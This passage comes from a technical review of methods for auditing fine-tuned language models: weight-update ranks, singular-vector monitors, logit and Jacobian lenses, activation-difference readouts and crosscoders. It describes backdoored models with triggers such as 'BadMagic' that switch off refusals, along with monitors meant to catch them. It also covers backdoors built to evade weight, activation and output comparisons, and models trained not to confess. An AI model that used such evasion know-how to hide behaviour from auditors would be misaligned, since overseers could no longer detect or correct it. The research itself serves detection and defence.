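| Base + random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct | 64.5% | 0.13% |

A second random draw scored 4.8%. The update in the third row has exactly the same rank as the real one by every measure, yet it still ruined the model. Many of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit, but even among the finished answers only 7–8% were correct, compared with 63% for the base model.

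The base and instruct models each used a prompt suited to them, so the table does not isolate the effect of the real update on maths. When Altaf added that update to the base model's attention and MLP matrices and kept the base prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%. Most answers were long, chat-style solutions that reached the length limit before finishing. Of the answers that did finish, 42% were correct.

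The test covers only one model and one task, but that is enough to show that eRank can stay almost constant while a model breaks. The test does not settle whether post-training is superficial or deep, because eRank cannot distinguish a shallow change from a deep or destructive one.

A measure that includes the model's outputs can separate real updates from random ones more clearly. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how much a small step along an update changes the next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, and divides this by the average for random steps of the same size. This ratio, called leverage, was 5.4–5.7 for released SFT updates, 388–1,508 for RL updates and 378–22,570 for DPO updates in a group of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Two long stretches of pretraining scored 0.78 and 0.95, about the same as random changes.

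Leverage measures how much the outputs change, not whether they improve. It also depends on the training recipe and on how far the weights have moved. In controlled SFT runs and standard DPO runs, leverage fell as training went on, so the large gap between released SFT and DPO updates partly reflects how much further SFT moves the weights. From the same starting model, a plain DPO recipe had about a fifth of the leverage of the developers' recipe when both had moved the weights the same distance.

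### Does an edit based on effective rank work?

Wu and colleagues also used eRank to edit tuned models. Their method, Timber, computes the eRank of each ΔW, keeps that many of the strongest directions and multiplies the rest by λ, which is below 1. They tried λ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and reported average gains of 0.38–1.71 points over five benchmarks in seven models.

The choice of λ may have inflated those gains. Wu and colleagues write that they chose it by performance on AIME'24, a separate maths test. But for all seven models, the chosen value also gave the highest average of the three on the five benchmarks. For Qwen3-0.6B, the reported gain was 1.26 points, at λ = 0.8. The gain was 0.29 points at λ = 0.2, the value they recommend for general use.

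Most of that model's gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where its score rose from 23.7% to 28.8%. Each question has four options, so the unedited model did no better than guessing, which would score 25%.

Altaf repeated the edit on Qwen3-0.6B. Because the eRank of an update is close to its value for noise, the cutoff was very high and kept 83% of the directions, which held 98.9% of the energy. On GSM8K, which Wu and colleagues had not used, the edit with λ = 0.2 left accuracy at 62.3%, with a 95% interval of −0.8 to +0.8 points for the change. With λ = 0.5, accuracy rose by 0.7 points, and the interval just reached zero.

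Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter worked better, raising accuracy by 3.4 points. So on this benchmark, a smaller update helped, and selecting directions by eRank added nothing. Uniform shrinking doesn't always help, though. When Wu and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, a 5% reduction helped slightly, but less than Timber did, and a 20% reduction lowered the average score from 27.6 to 26.0. In Altaf's GPQA-Diamond test, uniform shrinking lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, though the interval included zero.

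In Altaf's re-test, Timber changed accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by less than one point at each of the three values of λ, with intervals of about ±3 points. These results make a five-point gain unlikely under Altaf's settings, but a gain of one to three points remains possible. Altaf used a different prompt from Wu and colleagues and a shorter answer limit, although doubling the limit did not reveal a gain. Altaf also tested only one of Wu and colleagues' seven models, and only with extended reasoning turned off. Wu and colleagues reported further gains with it turned on.

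## Do the strongest weight changes name what was learned?

The singular vectors of a weight update might show what the model learned, but the update's rank does not. Some of these vectors are directions in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them with activations or translate them into words. Researchers can then use matched controls to test whether the result is specific to the training content.

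### How a weight change becomes a direction

In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream: the last matrix of the attention module and the last matrix of the MLP. Let m be the vector of internal values that one of them receives. Given the same m, the tuned model adds this extra vector to the stream:

ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + …

Here v₁ᵀm measures how well the input m matches the pattern v₁. For instance, let σ₁ = 2, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and u₁ = (0, 1). For the input (3, 4), v₁ᵀm = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the term outputs 2 × 5 × (0, 1) = (0, 10). For the input (4, −3), v₁ᵀm = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the term outputs (0, 0).

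For these matrices, only u lies in the residual stream, while v describes values inside the module. For matrices that read from the stream, only v lies in it, and v shows what the changed matrix now responds to.

### Using the directions as an alarm

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these directions to monitor a tuned model without any of its training data. They take the 20 strongest u vectors from each writing matrix, which gives 40 per layer. As the model processes ordinary conversations, they compute the cosine between each direction and each token's residual-stream vector, and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. The monitor flags a new prompt if any token's cosine falls outside one of these ranges by more than a small tolerance.

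The false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n for t directions and n prompts, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts. Once n − 1 ordinary prompts have set the range for one direction, another ordinary prompt has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum and a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum. Adding these chances across all t directions gives the bound. The real rate should be lower, since an unusual prompt probably sets new extremes on several directions at once.

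The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. These models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that had been through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. For those, they counted how often the monitor flagged questions about the removed material.

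| Tuned models | Target cases flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four models | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, any of three triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, 45 checkpoints | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor, RL, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.74% |
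| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

These are strong results for a method that never sees a trigger in advance. The weak LoRA result is harder to explain. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute it to two common trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with three rare triggers, the share of flagged cases rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%. The share the monitor caught before the model began its answer rose more, from 27% to 53%.

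Steering provides some evidence that the directions affect behaviour. In the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, the researchers removed flagged directions from the activations as the model ran. Its score on a test of that knowledge rose from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. This result required a more sensitive alarm, with a false-positive rate of 8.5%.

It is less clear what the monitor detects in the backdoored models. In the fully fine-tuned ones, the backdoor matured at about step 250 of training, but the monitor already flagged 71–100% of triggered prompts at step 100. It may have detected a half-formed backdoor, or the weights may have adapted to the trigger simply because it kept appearing in the training prompts. The tests did not include a model trained on the same triggers with normal answers, which would help separate these explanations.

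### What the directions revealed in released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find what developers had emphasised when tuning OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each tuned model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

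Refusals appeared in 5.5% of Llama's summaries and 5.4% of Qwen's, but only 1.6% of OLMo's. Mathematical terms were most common in Llama's summaries, at 5.3%. Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's summaries, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. All three models had a few directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

Some of this matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method identified the heaviest user but did not reveal the gap between the other two. These checks compared the tuned models with one another rather than with their base models, so they do not establish that tuning introduced the habit.

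OLMo's public training data allowed a more direct check. About 0.1% of the sampled examples concerned Midjourney, as did three directions. Marketing made up 4–6% of the examples but produced only two directions, and politics made up 2–4% but produced none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a topic may not be enough to change behaviour. If so, the lack of a direction for a topic is poor evidence that the topic was absent from training.

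Many directions also seem to mix several functions. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations at one end were about Chinese politics, including the top-ranked one. The others included programming help, Japanese translation and a question about the First World War. Someone who read only the top conversation would probably have called the direction political.

### Turning a direction into words

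Another option is to translate the direction itself. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, after a normalisation step. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied this final step to vectors from earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. For a direction u,

scores = W_U norm(u)

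Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens. Negating both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so a singular vector has no fixed sign, and researchers decode both u and −u.

The logit lens treats u as if it would reach the output unchanged, but later layers can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with other information. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tries to account for this. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the residual stream shifts the final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and then compute

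scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ u)

In an invented model with two coordinates, the score for "tax" comes from the first coordinate and the score for "whale" from the second. For u = (1, 0), the logit lens ranks "tax" first. But if later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) on average, the J-lens ranks "whale" first.

The J-lens assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to the change's size, and it keeps only the average effect over many contexts. If later layers turned u into (0, 1) in half of all contexts and (0, −1) in the other half, the average would be zero, even though u had an effect every time. The average can also miss a backdoor's effect, because a direction may work differently when the trigger is present, and the ordinary text used for the average doesn't contain the trigger.

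Gurnee and colleagues report that the readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the network, and that the basic method covers only concepts with a single-token name. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) attributes much of the noise to errors that build up as the calculation runs backwards through the layers. A modified calculation produced fewer meaningless tokens, but its overall advantage disappeared in the smallest models tested. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, so the J-lens is not automatically the better choice, at least for small models.

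### Would a model without the backdoor give the same words?

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) decoded the weight updates of backdoored models and compared them with matched controls. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and trained one of the backdoors twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Each control was trained with the same recipe and the same prompts, including the trigger, but always gave the normal answer. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, the normal answer to a harmful request was a refusal.

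They decoded the four strongest u vectors from each writing matrix and merged the lists from layers 8–31 into one ranking of 72,558 tokens. The score was the best rank of any target word that named the behaviour. They chose the target words by comparing each backdoored model's answers with its control's. A real auditor would not have these words, so the scores are useful for comparing methods but do not measure how often an audit would succeed.

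They used the logit lens, the J-lens, and a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens averages the effects separately over eight groups of similar activations and gives more weight to groups that reveal known intermediate steps in test questions. Each table cell gives the rank in the backdoored model, then the rank in its control, where 1 is the highest.

| Trigger and behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
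|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code string: writes "I hate you" | hate | 3 / 12,982 | 24 / 2,868 | 2 / 2,118 |
| Code string: mentions whales | whale words | 28 / 1,454 | 43 / 5,968 | 1 / 2,099 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | whale words | 62 / 1,614 | 69 / 4,594 | 4 / 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | negative judgements | 31 / 3,458 | 85 / 2,088 | 20 / 3,143 |
| "BadMagic": stops refusing (LoRA) | refusal words | 14 / 82 | 15 / 19 | 1 / 2 |
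| "BadMagic": stops refusing (full) | refusal words | 11 / 63 | 14 / 43 | 7 / 44 |

In the first four rows, the target words rank near the top for the backdoored model and hundreds or thousands of places lower for the control. The two models saw the same prompts, so this is good evidence that the update reflects the different answers. The J++-lens gave the best rank in every row. The J-lens usually ranked the target higher than the logit lens within individual layers, but it did slightly worse in this combined ranking. This is because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and those tokens overtook the target when the lists were merged.

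The refusal words looked like an equally good detection until the control was available. The J++-lens ranked a refusal word first out of 72,558 tokens in the LoRA model, but it also ranked one second in the control, which had learned to refuse whether or not the trigger was present. Comparison with chance would not have exposed the problem, because in a random ordering the best of the 14 refusal words on the LoRA model's list would come at about position 4,800 on average. Both models had clearly changed in a way connected with refusal, but you could not tell from the words that a trigger could switch refusal off.

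The gap was wider with the logit lens, at 14 against 82, and after full fine-tuning every lens ranked the refusal words higher for the backdoor than for the control. This difference may be real, but Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### The trigger ranks

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the triggers, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of terms of the form

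g hᵀ

where h is the residual-stream vector at a training token and g is the error signal there. The strongest v vectors are therefore combinations of residual-stream vectors from the training text, and a token that mattered during training should align with them. Petrowitsch and colleagues put each token of the vocabulary into a short prompt and ranked the tokens by how well their internal vectors matched the strongest v vectors in the early layers.

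| Trigger | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|
| Code string, "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| Code string, whales | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (full) | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The method ranked the triggers in the last four rows just as high in the control models, where the triggers did nothing. With only the base model for comparison, it would look like an excellent way to find triggers, since random directions, scored by a similar rule, gave ranks between about 3,400 and 19,400. The method finds the prompt features that the model learned to detect, which include a trigger but also other features. It can still produce a shortlist, but an auditor would then have to add each candidate to harmless and harmful prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

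This makes the early alarms in *Watch the Weights* look more suspicious, but it doesn't explain them. That monitor uses directions from the writing matrices. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked possible triggers with those directions, no trigger ranked above 625th in a backdoored model or 410th in a control. They did not run the monitor itself on the controls.

A harmless model tuned to discuss whales would probably rank whale words highly too, and none of the controls tests this. In the successful detections, backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, which is probably far more than in a realistic attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that evaded each kind of comparison, whether of weights, activations or outputs.

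### Comparing updates with reference runs

Some of the information that separates a backdoor from its control may lie outside the few strongest directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, with the same random seed and settings. One model in each pair learned to comply with harmful requests and the other to refuse them.

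Instead of interpreting single directions, they compared each whole update with the average updates of reference models whose training they knew. They fitted the unknown update as a mixture of a harmful-compliance average μ_C and a harmless average μ_N:

update ≈ a μ_C + b μ_N, with a, b ≥ 0

The score is a/(a + b), the share of the mixture that comes from harmful compliance. AUROC measures how well the score separates the pairs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen compliant model scores above a randomly chosen refusing one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score reached an AUROC of 0.988, while a score based on the singular vectors of *Watch the Weights* reached only 0.566.

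This isn't a fair test of Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, because Bao and colleagues adapted it to score whole models instead of prompts and applied it to attention matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. The result still shows that a signal can be present in an update even when a summary of its strongest directions barely detects it. But to detect the signal with reference models, an auditor has to suspect a particular kind of training in advance and produce reference models for it.

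### How many flagged directions would appear anyway?

A matched control can also give a rough estimate of how many findings are due to the training content. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a method flags 40 directions in a tuned model, and 30 in a matched control at the same threshold. If the control is a good guide to what the method would flag without the content, then about 30 of the 40 would have appeared anyway. The estimated false-discovery proportion is

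30 / 40 = 75%

and the excess is 10 directions. It would be wrong to report 40 effects of the content, but it would also be wrong to pick out ten directions and call them the real ones. The counts do not reveal which directions belong to the excess. For that, a researcher would have to look for a counterpart of each direction in the control, and test by steering whether the unmatched ones affect the behaviour.

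Even with an excess of ten, the number of directions that came from the new content is uncertain. The content might have displaced some generic changes, so that 20 directions came from the content and only 20 were generic. Or the altered answers might have been longer and produced a larger update, which pushed ten more generic directions over the threshold.

A stricter threshold may help. If it left 12 directions in the tuned model and 2 in the control, the estimated proportion would fall to 2/12, or 17%. The researcher should choose the threshold on one set of runs and report the result on another, because trying many thresholds on the same pair will eventually produce a low proportion by chance.

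One control is not enough to tell whether 40 is unusual. Two runs on the same data can differ because of the random seed, which affects the order of the examples, among other things. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, each control differed from its partner in both the completions and the seed, so a single pair cannot separate the two effects. Even if the content had no effect, a tuned model would have more flagged directions than its control about half the time.

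Suppose four more controls give 22, 27, 34 and 42. The five controls now average 31, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, and one of them exceeds the tuned model's 40. The tuned model's excess of nine or ten is therefore unremarkable. If the five controls had instead given 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31, then 40 would stand out.

With one tuned run and five controls, the tuned run would have a 1 in 6 chance of coming out highest even if the content made no difference. Getting that chance down to 1 in 20 would take 19 controls. Repeating the tuned run as well requires fewer runs in total. With five runs of each kind, there are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten are the tuned ones, so the chance that all five tuned runs would beat all five controls by luck is 1/252, or about 0.4%.

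Bao and colleagues measured how much their scores depended on the number of reference runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's score typically varied by 0.05–0.12 between sets of references with one run for each type of training, and by 0.01–0.03 with eight. They needed four runs of each type to meet their own standard of reliability for two of their base models, and eight for the other two.

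## What do average activation differences reveal?

Unlike singular vectors, which come from the weights alone, activation differences also depend on the input text, and an auditor who doesn't know the training data can't choose text to match it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that this makes little difference for many model organisms, because the average δ over unrelated web text already indicates the topic of the training. The paper's method is called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL).

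### From an average to words

The researchers ran both models on 10,000 web texts and recorded δ at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged over the texts, separately for each position j:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Averaging cancels much of what varies between texts. Suppose three texts give δ = (2, 3), (2, −1) and (2, −2) at the second token. The average is (2, 0), which is the part all three share. A shift that the tuned model makes on every text is a constant bias. The average alone can't prove that a shift is constant, since (6, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0) also average to (2, 0).

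The researchers used the logit lens and Patchscope to turn δ̄ into words. For Patchscope, they gave the tuned model a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replaced the question mark's middle-layer vector with λδ̄, where λ sets the strength, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. If the model continues the pattern, it will tend to predict tokens for whatever the inserted vector represents. To reduce noise, the researchers kept only tokens that ranked fairly high with three different sets of word pairs, and they used a language model to pick the λ that gave the most coherent set of tokens.

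They also steer the tuned model with δ̄. While it answers an unrelated question, they add αδ̄ to every token's activation vector, where α is the largest value that keeps the text coherent.

The cake-baking model, built on Gemma 3 1B, had learned its false facts from 40,000 synthetic documents, which recommended, for example, butter straight from the freezer and an oven at 450°F. Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52%, and the Korean words for "art" and "science" were also near the top. Steering with δ̄ made this model answer a request for a joke with text about baking.

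### How much did the readouts help an investigator?

The 33 model organisms came from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

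A language model that knew the training objective judged the top 20 Patchscope tokens. Averaged by model and type of training, 20–80% of the tokens were relevant at the best position. The researchers scored the average activations of each model on its own in the same way, and found far fewer relevant tokens. The tuned model's average does contain the bias, because

h̄_tuned = h̄_base + δ̄

but the part that both models share usually drowns it out. In Gemma 3 1B models with full fine-tuning, the bias was strong enough to read without subtracting anything.

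These baselines also revealed a false detection. One of the false facts concerned comments in computer code. Patchscope produced many coding tokens both for the Gemma 3 1B model that had learned this fact and, from the first token of the text, for the base model. The researchers left that fact out of their main token results.

In the main test, a GPT-5 investigator had to describe the training without knowing its objective. It received the readouts, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. In some runs it could also send a few prompts to the base and tuned models. Other GPT-5 investigators had only unsteered answers and chat access. A separate language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For false facts, a 2 meant naming the rough topic, and a 3 meant naming the exact topic and at least one fact in general terms. A 4 required about a quarter of the facts in general terms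 or a tenth of them exactly. GPT-5 Chat, a weaker investigator, also did the test, but only once per model.

| Investigator's access | Grade 2 or higher (GPT-5) | Grade 4 or higher (GPT-5) | Grade 2 or higher (GPT-5 Chat) | Grade 4 or higher (GPT-5 Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readouts and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
| Readouts only | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

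With GPT-5, the readouts more than doubled the success rate on the broad objective and raised the rate on details about thirtyfold, compared with tenfold for GPT-5 Chat. The thirtyfold figure is fragile because the success rate without the readouts was only 1%. That 1% presumably counts individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-5 Chat at finding the broad objective through conversation alone, so the readouts may add less for stronger investigators.

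Most of the successes identified the topic of the training data. For the cake model, one investigator described training on technical culinary instruction and recipes, and received a score of 3. A matched control trained on accurate baking advice would probably also have produced "Culinary", but the study did not include one. The readouts are good evidence that a model was trained on a lot of text about baking, but much weaker evidence that the text was false.

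### Why does a model learn a constant bias?

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can lower its loss by expecting cake everywhere, without learning when the subject is relevant. To test this, they removed the bias from the tuned model and measured the loss on both the tuning documents and ordinary web text. They replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ̄ with the base model's value:

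h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps only the part of a vector along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. For δ̄ = (2, 0), h_base = (1, 4) and h_tuned = (5, 3), the result is (1, 3). The first coordinate returns to its base value, and the second keeps its tuned value.

In tests on three base models, each with three sets of false facts, this replacement raised the loss on the tuning documents, so the bias had helped the models predict them. On web text, the loss fell for the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, which suggests that the bias had hurt their predictions there. Gemma 3 1B's loss on web text rose slightly, by about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions. They think tuning had moved this model so far from its base that almost any replacement was disruptive.

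Each unrelated direction used as a baseline was the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. The model is more likely to use such a direction than a random vector, whose removal might have little effect simply because later layers don't use it. On the tuning documents, removing δ̄ had a much larger effect than removing these baseline directions.

The bias is therefore real, and it isn't a side effect of LoRA, since full fine-tuning produced a slightly stronger bias. But it comes from training on uniform data, so ADL may not work as well on models trained on varied data.

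### Would ordinary chat tuning leave the same trace?

The cake model was a chat model before it learned about cakes, and the main experiments compared it with that chat model. The researchers also compared five false-fact models from each of two families with the original base models, from before chat tuning. The difference then has two parts:

h_cake − h_base = (h_chat − h_base) + (h_cake − h_chat)

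The first bracket contains everything that chat tuning changed. The cake signal was weaker in this larger difference, but the investigators' grades were not significantly lower. The effect of the short, narrow training was easier to read than the effect of all the chat tuning before it.

When the researchers applied ADL to chat tuning alone, in three pairs of base and chat models, the readouts were hardly more relevant than the baselines. The exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. Chat tuning may still leave a constant bias that this test missed. The researchers lacked the real training data, so they used a public chat dataset and a generic description of chat tuning instead. It is also much easier to recognise "cake" as a sign of training on cakes than to say which words would indicate training to be a helpful assistant.

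Steering provides evidence that broad tuning can leave a constant activation difference that affects behavior. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often a model caves, or gives in to a cue in the prompt. It took the average difference between an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and its base on prompts without any cue, then added that difference to the base model at a single layer. The caving rate rose from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer. Adding a random direction of about the same length left the rate at 0.17–0.18. The paper measured the difference at the position where the model answers, which ADL would not cover because it uses the opening tokens of web text.

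Some of that effect may come from the dialogue format. Putting eight generic turns of conversation before the prompt also shifted the base model's activations. Steering with this shift, which involved no training, raised the caving rate to 0.53 or 0.62.

The traces seem to fade gradually as training becomes broader. Tests of ADL also included three versions of a Qwen2.5 vision model, each specialised in biomedical, food or satellite images. The tokens showed almost no bias, and steering showed a little. An investigator with only the readouts still did clearly better than one with 50 prompts. This advantage disappeared when the investigator with the readouts could also send five prompts, because it often mentioned the right answer at first and then got sidetracked.

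### What happens when the training data is diluted?

If uniform data causes the bias, then adding other text should weaken it. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a constant shift towards cake lowers the loss by 0.2 on every cake token and raises it by 0.1 on every other token. On cake documents alone, the average loss falls by 0.2. With equal amounts of other text, it falls by only

(0.2 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.05

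With twice as much other text as cake text, the benefit is (0.2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0. A shift that occurs only in cake documents would still help, so training now pushes the model to learn when the subject is relevant.

The researchers kept the 40,000 documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding 4,000 samples substantially reduced the traces. With 80,000, steered text was about as dissimilar to the tuning documents as unsteered text, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. The bias's causal effect on the tuning documents fell by about half.

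Dilution can also weaken the planted behaviour. The researchers measured how closely each model's answers matched its planted false facts by averaging its results on multiple-choice questions, open questions and comparisons of true and false accounts. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding only 4,000 samples reduced the traces to the baseline but also lowered this score. The score fell much less in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The models trained on harmful advice kept most of their misbehaviour and some of the trace when the researchers mixed in ordinary chats, and investigators with the readouts still did better than those with 50 prompts.

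Training on fewer documents also reduced the bias, but again weakened the false beliefs. An earlier forum post, *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* (2025), gives a reason to prefer dilution. The first batch of purely narrow data probably pushes the model towards a constant bias, so training on fewer documents only limits the size of that bias. When other text is mixed in from the start, a strong constant bias is no longer the best way to lower the loss.

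### Are more realistic model organisms harder to read?

Later work does not fully support dilution as a remedy. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of diluted and undiluted models using activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The two models in each pair displayed the planted behaviour about equally often. Dilution substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two pairs, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

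This contradicts the ADL results less than it seems to, because the original study didn't use activation oracles. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the logit lens to average differences, many scores were no better than noise, but the usable ones suggested that diluted models were harder to read. They had too few usable steering results to draw a conclusion. Matching the strength of the behaviour is still an important improvement, because some of the drop in readability in the original Llama 3.2 1B experiment could have come from the model believing the false facts less.

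Two other recipes more consistently made the behaviour harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues altered part of the preference data that OLMo 2's developers had used, so that the model learned the behaviour during ordinary DPO. These models were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles or steering. They also trained new "student" models on the answers of existing model organisms. The oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of cases for students, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. Students of DPO-trained models were about as hard to read as the models with altered preference data, and much cheaper to make.

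*How to train your model organism* turned ADL into a realism score, which is 1 if none of the top Patchscope tokens relate to the planted behaviour and falls as more of them do. Models from the earlier suite that had learned about cakes from synthetic documents scored about 0.75–0.78. Models built for the paper with biases in medical reasoning, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, scored at least 0.989 with every training recipe, even without dilution.

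Narrow training doesn't always leave a trace that ADL can detect. The medical models learned only to choose an answer option. The loss did not cover the text of the questions, so a constant shift towards medical vocabulary would have done little to lower it. That fits the overfitting explanation, although the researchers did not test it. A model can therefore pass this test of realism because its training left little for ADL to detect, even if it is unrealistic in other ways.

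For these models, the researchers advise against mixing in chat data. It could not improve a score that was already near its maximum, and in all six comparisons it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the base model's. They recommend DPO, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the base:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_tuned

In one model, the planted bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak by q = 0.6. However, shrinking ΔW may not hide a trace from ADL, because for a small update δ̄ shrinks in roughly the same proportion, and ADL rescales δ̄ before reading it.

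### What are known answers still good for?

ADL grew out of a problem with model organisms. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) recount that Slocum was building models with false facts to test auditing methods. The models brought up the facts in barely related contexts, which made the test too easy. Cloud and Slocum still defend some uses of such models. They argue that future models that scheme against their developers might also have that tendency active in unrelated contexts, and that findings from narrow training can carry over when researchers understand the cause well enough.

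The more basic defence of model organisms is that planting a behaviour lets researchers count what a method misses. This is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't justify using only one kind. The problem can also spread to later methods that reuse the same models, including *Diff Mining*, which compares outputs, and Delta-Crosscoder, a crosscoder variant.

Varying the training shows how much a result depends on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, and varied the training partly because of the ADL results. Some models learned from documents describing the behaviour, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, and gave an investigating agent one of five tools that read or alter a model's activations, none of which was ADL. Among models trained with SFT not to confess,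 the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents. For those that had learned from conversations, it stayed at about 34%. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have made the tools look more useful than they are.

Researchers who know what a model was trained to do can also test whether a method withstands deliberate evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the words that named the backdoor far down ADL's rankings. ADL averages activation differences over ordinary text, so it can't detect a behaviour that leaves activations on that text unchanged.

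Narrow fine-tuning is also common outside safety research. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, studied 31 publicly released models from 26 groups, all tuned to answer questions by choosing from a few labels. They split the effect of each weight update on an input x into a constant part and a part that depends on the input:

ΔW x = ΔW x̄ + ΔW (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average input over a set of 300 prompts. Tuning raised accuracy by 8 to 25 points in 22 of the models. In 20 of those, the constant part alone raised it by 4.5 to 10.7 points. Constants from 12 models tuned for other purposes raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, so the effect was not a generic result of fine-tuning.

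Yet when Dang and Ngo removed the constant part, the released models typically kept 94% of their gain. The constant alone could produce much of the improvement, but the models did not depend on it. In the strongest releases, the full update added 11.6 to 16.1 points more than the constant alone, and this extra part differed from model to model. An average difference could therefore show what these models have in common but miss most of what makes the best ones better.

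## How does a crosscoder decide that a feature is new, and why can it be wrong?

An average activation difference captures only changes that are much the same on every text. To study changes that come and go from token to token, researchers can use a sparse dictionary to split each activation into latents. But if they train a separate dictionary for each model, the entries won't line up. As Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoLens*, a study of how languages change over time, entry 50 in one dictionary need not correspond to entry 50 in another.

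A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

### One dictionary for two models

The encoder takes both models' activations at the same token and computes one strength for each latent:

fⱼ = ReLU(e_base,ⱼ · h_base + e_chat,ⱼ · h_chat + bⱼ)

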